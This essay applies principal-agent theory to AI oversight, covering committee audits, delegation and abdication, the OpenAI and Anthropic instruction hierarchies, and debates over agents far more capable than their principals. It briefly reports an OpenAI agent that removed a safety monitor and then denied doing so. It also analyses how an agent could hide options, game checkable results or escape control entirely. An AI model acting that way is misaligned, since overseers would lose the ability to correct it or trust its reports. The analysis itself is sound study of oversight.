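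Gailmard (2009) shows in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* that several principals can lose control even if they all want the same thing. In his model, two legislative committees both value an agency's project. They can see the project's final cost, but not how much of it was unavoidable. The agency knows how much was unavoidable, and it can save money by working harder.

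If the committees reward an agency generously for cutting the cost of a difficult project, an agency with an easy project can pretend that its project is difficult and collect the same reward for little work. The committees make this pretence less attractive by demanding smaller savings on projects that appear difficult, accepting some waste to avoid overpaying.

Suppose fully informed principals would want the agency to save 10 million on every project, unavoidable costs are evenly distributed, and the burden of saving grows with the square of the amount saved. For a project whose unavoidable cost is 3 million above the lowest possible, Gailmard's equations imply that a single principal would settle for savings of 7 million, while two separate committees would get only 4 million. To reduce its own payments to the agency, each committee weakens the agency's incentive to save and ignores the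 extra cost to the other committee.

If the committees learned the project's unavoidable cost, they could again get savings of 10 million, and having two principals would do no harm. They therefore have a strong joint interest in an audit.

### Who pays for oversight

An audit by one principal often informs the rest, so each may wait for another to conduct one. Suppose ten government departments use the same AI system, and an audit of it would cost 12 and be worth 3 to each department. The audit would be worth 30 to them together, well above its cost, but a department that paid for it alone would lose 9, so none does. McCubbins cites Louis Fisher's similar explanation for weak congressional oversight, that individual members have little incentive to provide a benefit that everyone shares.

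Gailmard's model has two principals instead of ten, but the logic is the same. He shows that shared benefits do not always lead to too little oversight. If the audit cost only 2, a single department would gain by paying for it, though each might still wait for another to pay. If it cost more than 30, the departments would be right to do without it. Oversight is too low only when it costs more than it is worth to any one principal but less than it is worth to all of them together.

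Private rewards can also solve the problem. A committee chair who exposes waste may win publicity that she does not have to share. If the audit brought the head of one department credit worth 10 to her department, the department would gain 13 in total and would pay the audit's cost of 12. But publicity gives principals more reason to investigate dramatic failures than dull ones.

The departments could also split the cost, at 1.2 each, or set up a joint body to do the work. Congress funds the Government Accountability Office in a similar way. Gailmard suggests that the large expansion of committee staff under a 1946 law may have been a joint attempt to make oversight cheaper.

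More reliable audits can make principals less likely to learn the truth, because each may rely on another to audit. Suppose two committees share audit results, each would gain 20 from learning the truth, an audit costs 4, and audits succeed independently. If each audit succeeds 70 percent of the time, a second one raises the chance of learning the truth to 91 percent. This increase is worth 4.2 to the committee that pays for it, so both committees audit. If the success rate rises to 75 percent, a second audit is worth only 3.75 to either committee, so only one of them audits. The chance of learning the truth falls from 91 to 75 percent, and the committees' joint gain after costs falls from 28.4 to 26. Better tools for monitoring AI systems could have the same effect if each overseer relied on another to use them.

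Creating committees that specialise in oversight may not help either. Gailmard finds that when oversight becomes a larger part of committees' work, they do too little of it across a wider range of audit costs, because each committee's audit also becomes more valuable to the others. He cites Joel Aberbach's finding that specialised oversight committees had less developed information networks than other committees, but regards it as only suggestive.

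Fire-alarm oversight could avoid the problem, since legislators get information from complaints almost free. Gailmard replies that interest groups may not know what the audit would reveal, such as how much of a project's cost was unavoidable. As the expertise gap widens and audits become more expensive, fewer principals can justify paying for one alone. Voters are in the weakest position because each has so little to gain. If 50 million people would each gain a dollar from an audit that cost 10 million dollars, none of them would have reason to pay for it alone.

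### Whose instructions an AI system follows

When a tax authority uses a commercial AI system, a private company becomes one of the system's principals. The company trains the system, the authority deploys it, and officials or taxpayers give it instructions. The electorate, in turn, is supposed to control the authority. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, but they note that different organisations may do these things and that this makes alignment harder.

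These principals have different means of control. Common agency assumes that the agent responds to rewards, as an official responds to praise or embarrassment. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at unprecedented speed and scale. Training and instructions control an AI system more directly. Any user can give instructions, but the company usually controls the training.

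OpenAI's Model Spec (revised in October 2026) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and it includes a ranking of whose instructions come first. OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers are the organisations that build applications on OpenAI's models. For example, a tax authority that built an advice service for the public would be a developer, and a taxpayer who asked the service a question would be a user.

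The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found the ranking essentially unchanged, with the Model Spec still the only source of instructions at the highest level. No customer, not even a government, can issue an instruction at that level.

Suppose OpenAI's boundaries allow any policy from 0 to 8, and the tax authority tells the system to stay between 3 and 6. A user who wants 8 gets 6. Voters who want 1 have to persuade the authority to lower its minimum, while those who want 9 cannot get it from this system even if the authority agrees.

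Ranking principals by authority has an advantage over letting them block or outbid each other, because the system is supposed to follow the instruction with more authority when two conflict, so disagreement does not give it more freedom. But the ranking applies to kinds of principal and does not determine what a group wants. An assembly of 100 members using the system together would still need a way to combine their views, and the choice of method could decide the result.

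OpenAI's power in the top position depends on how narrow its boundaries are. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a small set of rules that customers cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can. The fixed rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking itself. Most voters probably want such limits. The authority's instructions would usually decide routine questions of tax or benefits.

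In the same document, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal and deliberately does not tell its models to pursue the public good as they see it. It argues that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. The October version, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A system that followed this guidance would not try to work out the people's preference for itself, so it would not have to resolve a majority cycle. It also would not treat the electorate as a principal, so voters could influence it only indirectly, through the law and the public bodies that use it.

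Anthropic's equivalent document, a constitution for its Claude models, sets a similar order. In the January 2026 version, Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it, generally trusted in that order. The order is not strict, because users keep some protections that businesses cannot remove, and Claude may refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. A model that relies more on its own judgement has more freedom to resist a company that abuses its position, but also to resist an elected government whose instructions it considers wrong.

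Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A week before the new version appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

If the models did follow these rankings, citizens would have unequal control over them. In an election, a citizen who works for OpenAI has one vote, like everyone else. But according to the company's March account, anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Members of the public can send comments, which OpenAI says have led to many changes, but they have no vote. People who use the system can direct its work on their own requests, but people who never use it lack even that control,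 including those whose tax bills depend on it.

Citizens can recover some of their equal share through their government. A government can switch to another company's system, or train its own model, if the alternative is good enough. It can also pass laws that limit what AI companies may build into their systems. But citizens of other countries cannot vote for the American legislators who can best regulate OpenAI. Even Americans need the House, the Senate and the president to agree. If those three wanted limits of 2, 5 and 8 and OpenAI set its limit at 7, they could not agree on a law to change it, just as they could not agree to overturn an agency's policy of 7. Unlike the agency's head, the people who set OpenAI's limit would not have been appointed by an elected official.

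## When delegation becomes abdication

Principals can lose control of an agent because they disagree with each other, or because they cannot or do not want to supervise it. Political scientists spent decades arguing about whether this had happened to the US Congress. The abdication hypothesis holds that Congress has handed so many decisions to presidents and agencies that it no longer controls what they do.

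### Why Congress might have lost control

Max Weber thought officials could escape control by keeping their knowledge secret. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen turned this worry into a model in which a bureau seeks the largest budget it can get, only the bureau knows what its work costs, and it offers the legislature a single package to take or leave.

Suppose a legislature values the first safety inspection at 100 and each further one at 1 less, and every inspection costs 60. The legislature would want 40 inspections, which would leave it 820 better off. The bureau instead offers 80 inspections for 4,800. The legislature accepts because they are worth 4,840 to it, but it gains only 40. A legislature that knew the true cost and could make a counter-offer would insist on 40.

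The political scientist Theodore Lowi put more of the blame on how Congress organises delegation. In *The End of Liberalism*, as McCubbins summarises it, Lowi argued that when each specialised agency gets its own programme, policy comes from bargaining among the agency's officials, the legislators most involved and organised interests. Regulators need the industry's cooperation and information, and they lack the resources to fight it in court indefinitely. Voters and Congress as a whole have little influence on the result.

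The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argued in 1993 that delegation lets legislators escape responsibility. They can vote for clean air and leave an agency to announce who must pay for it. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, objects that abdication for the sake of re-election does not fully explain how Congress behaves. Legislators keep trying to influence agency decisions, which they would have little reason to do if they cared only about re-election.

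A wider expertise gap would worsen the problems that Weber and Niskanen described, but the problems that Lowi and Schoenbrod described could arise even if legislators understood everything their agencies did.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. It also sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, and investigated undertakers and used-car dealers. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the most controversial investigations. Many people concluded that the agency had been out of control.

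Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, argued that the FTC had been doing what its Senate subcommittee wanted, and that the subcommittee had then changed. They had described the study a year earlier in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. To measure what senators wanted, they used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. These ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues.

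Weingast and Moran then compared the subcommittee's ratings with the FTC's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, which protects borrowers, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law meant to protect small businesses.

After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. On this account, the new subcommittee used the 1979 hearings to reverse policies that the old one had encouraged.

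The statistics are weaker evidence than the story suggests. They stop in 1976, so they cannot show whether the FTC followed the new subcommittee. McCubbins's later summary, that the FTC changed its cases after the subcommittee's membership changed, therefore goes beyond the data. The FTC and the senators might also have both been responding to the consumer movement. According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, the original analysis had serious problems, and the researchers redid it in 1986.

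Even if the FTC did follow its subcommittee, that would not show that Congress as a whole controlled the agency. Weingast and Moran conclude that agencies respond well to their committees but that the committees may be unrepresentative of Congress, and Lowi could have accepted most of this.

Terry Moe argued in 1987 that the theory of congressional dominance covered at length why legislators would want control, but did little to explain why agencies behave as they do or how presidents also influence them. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, quote this criticism and add that a president has his own voters and constitutional powers, so he is not simply Congress's agent. When Congress gives way to such a president, they call it acquiescence, to distinguish it from both delegation and abdication.

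### Why control and neglect look alike

A lack of hearings does not show whether Congress has delegated its power or abdicated it. Congress may be inactive because it pays no attention to the agency, or because the agency expects Congress to reverse decisions it opposes and therefore avoids making them.

Weingast and Moran disputed critics' claim that rare congressional hearings prove neglect, but rare hearings don't prove control either. A better test is whether the agency changes course when Congress's wishes change and nothing else does. That test is hard to apply because a new Congress often arrives with a new president or a change in public opinion.

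The same ambiguity arises when an official reviews an AI system's decisions and approves all of them. The system may be making good decisions, or the official may be unable to find the bad ones. The official's employer could test this by inserting deliberate errors, but only errors that its staff knew how to make.

### Four ways to control an agent

Kiewiet and McCubbins argue in *The Logic of Delegation* (1991) that the issue is how well Congress delegates, not how much. According to Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, they concede that Congress cannot adequately monitor its agents after the fact, but they identify four kinds of control it can combine. Each of these controls depends on the principal's judgment.

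| Control | What the principal does | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contract design | Sets duties and rewards so that the agent gains by serving it | The results it rewards |
| Screening and selection | Picks an agent that wants what it wants | The candidates' aims |
| Monitoring and reporting | Inspects, requires reports and hears complaints | Whether the information is accurate |
| Institutional checks | Gives someone else the power to block the agent | Whether that person will use the power well |

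Congressional parties, for example, screen their leaders, who tend to come from the ideological middle of the party. The House and Senate also place institutional checks on their own committees. McCubbins argues that these checks partly answer Lowi, because the budget and appropriations committees can reject what a specialised committee wants for its favoured agency.

Kiewiet and McCubbins's most contested example is the Bureau of the Budget. Congress created it in 1921 to help the president propose a single budget. It later gained the power to review agencies' spending requests, legislative proposals and prepared testimony before Congress saw them. Supporters of the abdication hypothesis argued that Congress was giving up both its power over spending and its sources of information.

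Kiewiet and McCubbins reply that the Republican majority of 1921 wanted lower spending and saw the bureau as a way to get it. The bureau also could not cut Congress off from the agencies, because Congress could order an agency to provide information and the bureau could not approve an agency head's answers to questions in advance. Whittington and Carpenter, by contrast, count the president's budget system among the major changes in which Congress did not substantially get its way.

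### The knowledge and incentive conditions

Lupia and McCubbins observe that legislatures rarely give up their authority on purpose. They can usually still pass a law to reverse an agency's actions. A legislature that can still reward and punish an agency has abdicated only if the agency's hidden knowledge leaves legislators unable to tell helpful actions from harmful ones.

*Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) sets out two conditions that can protect a principal when an expert agent proposes to replace an existing policy. McCubbins later called them the knowledge condition and the incentive condition. The knowledge condition holds if the principal can tell whether it would be better off with the proposal than with the existing policy. The incentive condition holds if the agent does best by proposing what is best for the principal.

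| Knowledge condition | Incentive condition | Result for the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | It gets its ideal policy |
| Holds | Fails | It can reject any change for the worse |
| Fails | Holds | The agent proposes its ideal policy, though it may mistakenly reject it |
| Fails | Fails | It may accept a change for the worse |

Either condition alone keeps the principal from ending up worse off than under the existing policy, provided that policy stays in place until the principal decides. If the agent can act first, the principal may recognise the harm but be unable to undo it.

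To meet the knowledge condition, the principal only has to know whether a proposal is better than the existing policy. It does not have to know how the proposal works, how much better it is, or what the best policy would be. This is why McCubbins says that legislators need not master technical detail. In his view, they can get plenty of information from staff, interest groups and citizens, and their difficulty is judging which of it is accurate. Informed rivals and penalties for lying can help them judge this.

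Lupia and McCubbins conclude that legislators who look docile may be in control, because experts who expect scrutiny will propose what legislators want. They compare members of three national legislatures by how many informed rivals could contradict an expert and how freely members could act on what they learned.

They rank American legislators first. The House, the Senate and the president compete to set policy, and members depend less on party leaders because they win their nominations in primary elections. British backbenchers come last, since the upper house is weak and party leaders have much more power over members' careers. Japanese legislators fall in between, partly because the party that governed until 1993 had its own policy committees, which could check what ministers said.

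This ranking is based on the countries' institutions, not on how often legislators got their way, but it does show that knowledge is useful only to someone who can act on it. A British backbencher may understand that a minister's plan is bad and still be unable to stop it. A government that has dismissed its own experts could be in the same position with an AI system.

### When the principal cannot judge the results

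Lupia and McCubbins's criterion depends on whether the principal can tell good results from bad ones, not directly on the size of the expertise gap. Suppose a city hands ambulance dispatch to an AI system whose reasoning no official can follow. The city could use its old method in alternate weeks and compare how many patients survived. If more survived in the AI weeks, officials would have good reason to keep the system. They could make the same comparison with a system a hundred times more capable, provided it did not manipulate the records.

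Suppose a government asks the same system how to reform pensions for the next fifty years. The government cannot try two reforms on the same country, and most of the results will arrive after the people who chose the reform have left office. It would have the same problem with a much less capable adviser. The size of the expertise gap still matters indirectly, because a more capable agent may be better at making bad results look good.

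A principal that cannot judge either proposals or results may keep all its formal powers, but it has no reason to use them against one proposal rather than another. It can only accept everything or refuse everything. If a helpful proposal is worth 10 to the principal and a harmful one leaves it worse off by 10, accepting everything is better on average only when more than half of the proposals are helpful.

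| Share of proposals that help | Accept everything | Refuse everything | Tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| 40% | −2 | 0 | +4 |

Accepting half the proposals at random would not help, since the principal would get, on average, half the gain or loss from accepting them all. It could accept everything on one subject and refuse everything on another, but it would still be deciding without being able to tell good proposals from bad within each subject.

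The principal also cannot treat the share of helpful proposals as fixed, because the agent decides what to propose. If the principal accepts everything, only the agent's own aims keep that share from falling. Lupia and McCubbins likewise argue that the consequences of abdication in general depend entirely on whether the agent wants what the principal wants. A principal that has abdicated may therefore do very well if the agent is loyal.

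The principal's only protection is now the incentive condition, and the principal cannot confirm that it holds. The most natural evidence would be a record of good decisions, which the principal cannot judge. Good results that people can check, in ambulance dispatch for example, would be some evidence of good intentions in pension advice. But an agent that knew which results people could check would have reason to do well on those whatever its aims were.

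When the knowledge condition fails, the incentive condition weakens too. McCubbins notes that a principal who learns what an agent's actions will do can use that knowledge to motivate the agent. A principal that can't tell good decisions from bad ones cannot reward the good ones, so an agent that behaves well only for rewards has less reason to do so. An extreme expertise gap could therefore remove both safeguards.

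### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian prime minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement. Rama said it would be immune to bribes and intimidation and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

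The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, had first built Diella as a chatbot using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción...*. The presidential decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he could overrule it. Parliament could remove Rama, but it hardly examined the arrangement. When Rama presented Diella there, opposition members banged their fists and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*.

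A year later AKSHI itself was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). IntelliNews reported that Diella's development was not among the tenders allegedly affected. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

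Rama was still promoting Diella in late September 2026. He told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). It is unclear how many tenders, if any, Diella has decided.

Rama's case for Diella rests on the incentive condition, since software cannot benefit from a bribe. But the people who write the terms of a tender, choose the system's data and maintain its software could still take bribes. Giving Diella a minister's title does not make those people more honest and may draw attention away from them.

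The knowledge condition is easier to meet in procurement than in pension reform. A losing bidder knows what it offered and can often tell when a worse offer has won, so its appeal gives the government useful information. If the prosecutors are right, the kidnappers were trying to suppress such complaints. A much more capable system might reject bids for reasons that no bidder could follow. Appeals would reveal less, and Albanians would depend even more on the honesty of the people who ran the system.

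## Does agency theory apply to agents far more capable than their principals?

Economists and political scientists developed agency theory to explain how people work for other people. A dispute about whether it also applies to much more capable AI agents began in 2019, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of a society that relied on AI. In his account, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, and these goals increasingly differ from what people want. Some systems also seek influence, and eventually people can no longer regain control.

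The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear did not fit the large literature on agency failures. Agents can earn agency rents, extra pay they get because the principal cannot see everything they know and do. Economists have found many things that increase rents and losses, such as noisy results and agents who coordinate easily, but greater intelligence is not among them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents.

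Hanson thought it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If agents always waste a tenth of the potential value, a principal keeps 90 when that value is 100, and 900 when a more productive agent raises it to 1,000. He also suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with cleverer ministers. He put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

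The argument's weak step is treating a perfectly rational agent as infinitely intelligent. A rational agent in these models picks the best option from a short list that the modeller has written. In the spatial model, for example, the agent can only choose a policy. It cannot falsify the results or talk the principal out of a cap, so extra intelligence would not help it. Researchers may have found no special problem with smarter agents because hardly anyone has modelled them.

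### What the literature leaves out

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked for models of agents far more capable than their principals. After searching the literature and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists more often study principals who are more rational than their agents, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Carlier and Davidson did not explain how they searched, so their count is only a rough guide.

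They added that agency models are brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusions. In the models from earlier sections, for example, taking advice is much worse than delegating when one shock applies to every policy, but it can be just as good when outcomes follow a random path. The finding that losses are modest therefore depends on the model.

Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Many people who worry about AI fear an accident in which a system does something its designers never thought of. These models rule out such surprises by assumption, so their results are not evidence that such accidents are unlikely.

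Carlier and Davidson also argued that Christiano's scenario does not require unusually high rents. An agent could earn ordinary rents, save them and later use the money against its principal. A model that ends when the agent is paid would not include that loss.

Hanson answered that his claim was about the burden of argument, and that he had not called the literature strong evidence against Christiano. He wrote that anyone can object to any theory by pointing to its assumptions. Ordinary principals already overlook a great deal, he argued, so economists would have had strong reason to build better models if this made the standard ones fail. In his view, critics should either show that AI differs in kind or scale from the human cases, or build better models themselves.

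Carlier and Davidson accepted that a break with past experience counts against the most extreme scenarios, but they thought a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would naturally produce such a break. The literature is therefore weak evidence for either side. Hanson's demand for better models was reasonable, and economists have since met part of it.

### Options the principal has never considered

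Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. A town can plan for a flood that it gives a 1 percent chance, but not if it has never thought of floods. In a model of unawareness, the modeller writes down every possibility but lets the principal consider only some of them. The agent then decides which others to mention before the principal sets its terms.

*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) applies this to the choice of a cap. In the running example, with a bias of 2 and shocks between −10 and 10, a principal that knew every policy would set the cap at 8. Suppose instead that the principal has never thought of any policy between 6 and 10. The paper's equations imply that the agent should reveal all of these policies except those between about 6.3 and 9.7. The nearest policies the principal then knows to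 its preferred cap of 8 are 6.3 and 9.7, which are equally far away. It therefore loses nothing by permitting 9.7 as well, and in the model it does so.

Hiding the moderate options reduces the agent's expected loss from 1.07 to 0.37 and raises the principal's from 3.47 to 3.82. If the principal already knew about option 8, the agent would have no reason to hide anything. Auster and Pavoni found some support for this pattern in a survey of about 1,400 Italian investors. Those who knew less about finance reported that advisers offered them fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme.

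The principal loses little extra because it lists the policies it permits. If it listed only what it forbade, the agent could take any action missing from the list and would have no reason to disclose it. The principal's loss would then depend on which actions the model included. If the worst hidden action suited the agent best, the principal would bear all the harm, whether that was 20 units or 20 million.

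The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted thought that such models teach little, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions about what the principal does not know. Hanson replied that supply and demand is just as simple and still useful. The models give some unexpected results about what agents will disclose, but they cannot show how much harm an undisclosed action would do.

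Whether an agent tells its principal about possibilities the principal hasn't considered depends on who gains from the principal's ignorance. Suppose a government believes that a part costs its contractor either 60 or 80 to make, and offers 80 to be sure of getting it. A contractor whose cost was 100 would have to refuse, so it would explain that such costs are possible. A contractor with a new method that cost 20 would take the 80 and say nothing. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, prove more generally that when the principal is unaware only of lower costs, no contractor tells it about them.

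Ignorance can also lead a principal to delegate more for a bad reason. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) describes an investor who has never considered that the economy might boom. She sees no harm in permitting very aggressive investments because she cannot imagine her adviser choosing them. The less she is aware of, the more she permits, so the adviser has more reason to keep her unaware.

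In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2023) asks how a principal could get an expert to disclose everything. In one example, an investor has not considered that the value of his assets depends on the exchange rate. If his broker explains this, the investor can choose a different asset for each exchange rate.

| Arrangement | Investor's expected payoff | Broker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Broker says nothing | 3 | 2 |
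| Broker explains, investor chooses freely | 5 | 1 |
| Broker explains and can veto any change | 4 | 3 |

A broker who expects the investor to choose freely discloses nothing. Both do better if the investor promises to keep his original choice unless the broker agrees to change it. Piermont proves that full disclosure requires such a promise, and doubts that a politician drafting a law could credibly promise a scientific adviser a veto.

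These models only partly fill the gap that Carlier and Davidson found. Their principals lack information about what is possible, but they understand anything the agent reveals and calculate perfectly. In other recent work, the principal has a different advantage. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal knows how the world works and the agent is mistaken. In *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), the principal does not know how likely any state of the world is but knows the agent's preferences. None of these models has a principal who could hear a full explanation and still not understand it.

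### Who enforces the contract

Agency theory also usually assumes that someone can enforce the agent's contract. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a standard result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort: if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls it perfectly, even if their aims conflict. But the contract won't control an agent that can ignore it.

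AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed Hanson's example of a young monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom strong institutions would punish for serious betrayal.

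The cases of child rulers deposed by their advisers show that a principal can lose far more than an agency rent when nobody can restrain the agent. They do not show that a wider gap in ability makes betrayal more likely. As one reader replied, that would require comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones.

Carlier and Davidson thought people could still enforce contracts with AI systems about as intelligent as themselves, or could use other powerful systems to do it. They also expected people to stop using AI if they found they could not enforce these contracts. This expectation is less reassuring if a government discovers the problem only when an agent first breaks an important limit.

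Developers generally train AI systems rather than sign contracts with them. Training often uses a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour. If training gave a system exactly the right aims, nobody would need to enforce anything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts, because designers cannot foresee every situation or measure everything they value.

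When the agent is a person, courts and shared customs fill many of the gaps in a contract. A builder whose contract only requires clearing a site quickly still knows not to bury the neighbour's car. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn such unwritten terms. They consider their ideas more speculative for systems that might rewrite their own reward functions or manipulate people, because such systems could change the terms.

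### Checks that fail together

Rost argues that human institutions, as well as economists' models, depend on those who govern and those they govern having roughly comparable minds. A central bank publishes its minutes. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can question the bank's governor, and if his answers are evasive, politicians can replace him. But each check requires somebody who can judge the bank's performance. Legislators who lost that ability would learn little from the minutes or the answers, and would not know whether a new governor would be any better.

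If three checks each independently miss 20 percent of abuses, fewer than 1 percent get past all three. If all three miss the same abuses, 20 percent get through, and a fourth check of the same kind would not help.

Rost supports part of this argument with evidence of how much the checks in existing institutions rely on overseers' judgement. Other parts are assumptions, including that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, which favours the AI, and that it is a single system with no rivals to check it, which counts against it.

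Rost also distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. A Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a sentencing program whose maker kept its workings secret. That program was opaque, but disclosure would have let people understand it. A system is incomprehensible if people could not follow its reasoning even with full access. Rost expects a vastly more capable system to be incomprehensible, on the grounds that its advantage would come from reasoning that people cannot do. But a system might also excel by searching faster or more thoroughly, and produce results that people can check, such as a mathematical proof.

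The argument also depends heavily on its definition of a radical gap. Rost calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to sustain the checks, so the checks fail by definition. To a related charge of circularity, Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks mostly pass on accountability, while the sentencing program partly fails on legitimacy. This is a fair defence of the tests, but it does not show that any actual AI system would create a radical gap. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess the results, which would keep the gap from becoming radical.

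### Agent or trustee?

Some scholars think the principal-agent model misdescribes very independent bodies, because their principals never wanted obedience. Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, distinguishes delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility. A government that wants efficiency hires an expert to do what it would have done itself with the same knowledge. A government that wants credibility appoints an agent, such as an independent central bank, to keep a promise that the government might be tempted to break.

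Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, applies a similar idea to international courts. States choose trustees for their reputation or professional norms and give them independent authority. Alter argues that threats to rewrite a trustee's mandate are therefore harder to use and less effective than threats against an ordinary agent. Politicians seldom take such powers back. Thatcher et al. (2022), in *Reversing delegation*, find that politicians have often widened the powers of unelected bodies. They also find that politicians who wanted to curb one often relied on existing controls or did not comply with its decisions.

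Trustees do not necessarily need less oversight. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European law and found, to his surprise, that legislators generally put more constraints on powers they had delegated for credibility than on those delegated for efficiency. States can also keep control through appointments, which Elsig and Pollack study at the World Trade Organization in *Agents, trustees, and international courts* (2012). The United States later blocked new appointments to the organisation's appeals body, leaving it with too few members to hear cases by December 2019.

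A trustee needs a different kind of oversight. The trustee of a family fund may refuse a beneficiary who demands cash, but he must keep accounts and may not spend the money on himself. An overseer has to judge whether he served the fund's purpose, which can be harder than judging whether he obeyed. In a talk summarised by the European Commission, Majone said that the Commission lacked the expertise to judge choices made by its agencies' scientists, so nobody was clearly responsible when something went wrong. He proposed making the head of the agency, typically a former scientist, fully responsible.

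A government could likewise make a named official answer for everything an AI system did. An official who expected to take the blame would have good reason to refuse a system she could not check. But if no person could check it, holding her responsible would establish whom to punish without making mistakes easier to find.

The case for calling a highly capable AI system a trustee is also weaker than it looks, because its knowledge justifies delegating to it for efficiency but doesn't justify making it hard to overrule. States can choose judges by reputation because other lawyers can assess those judges' past rulings. If only other AI systems could assess an AI trustee's work, its reputation would be no more reliable than their assessments.

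### Building AI delegation on agency theory

Some AI researchers use agency theory to design systems in which one AI agent assigns work to others. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that a supervising agent often cannot see what its subordinates have read or how they reached an answer. The paper proposes borrowing economists' remedies, including better screening, monitoring and rewards.

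In one example, a mine owner cannot see how hard a miner works. A bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise proposes steering AI agents with payments that depend on observable results. Both proposals suit work whose results the principal can recognise, such as finding gold. A government cannot recognise a good fifty-year pension plan so easily.

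Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, draw more on the study of organisations. They would match oversight to the task, using automatic checks where results are easy to verify and trusted agents or expensive supervision where they are not. They would limit irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade, more strictly than drafting an email. They also ask how many AI agents one person can reliably supervise before fatigue causes mistakes.

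Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where it means a difference in rank or skill so steep that junior crew members do not speak up about a senior colleague's mistake. They worry that an AI agent will be too deferential to question a bad instruction. An official formally in charge of an AI system could be similarly deferential to it if he knows that it is far more capable than he is.
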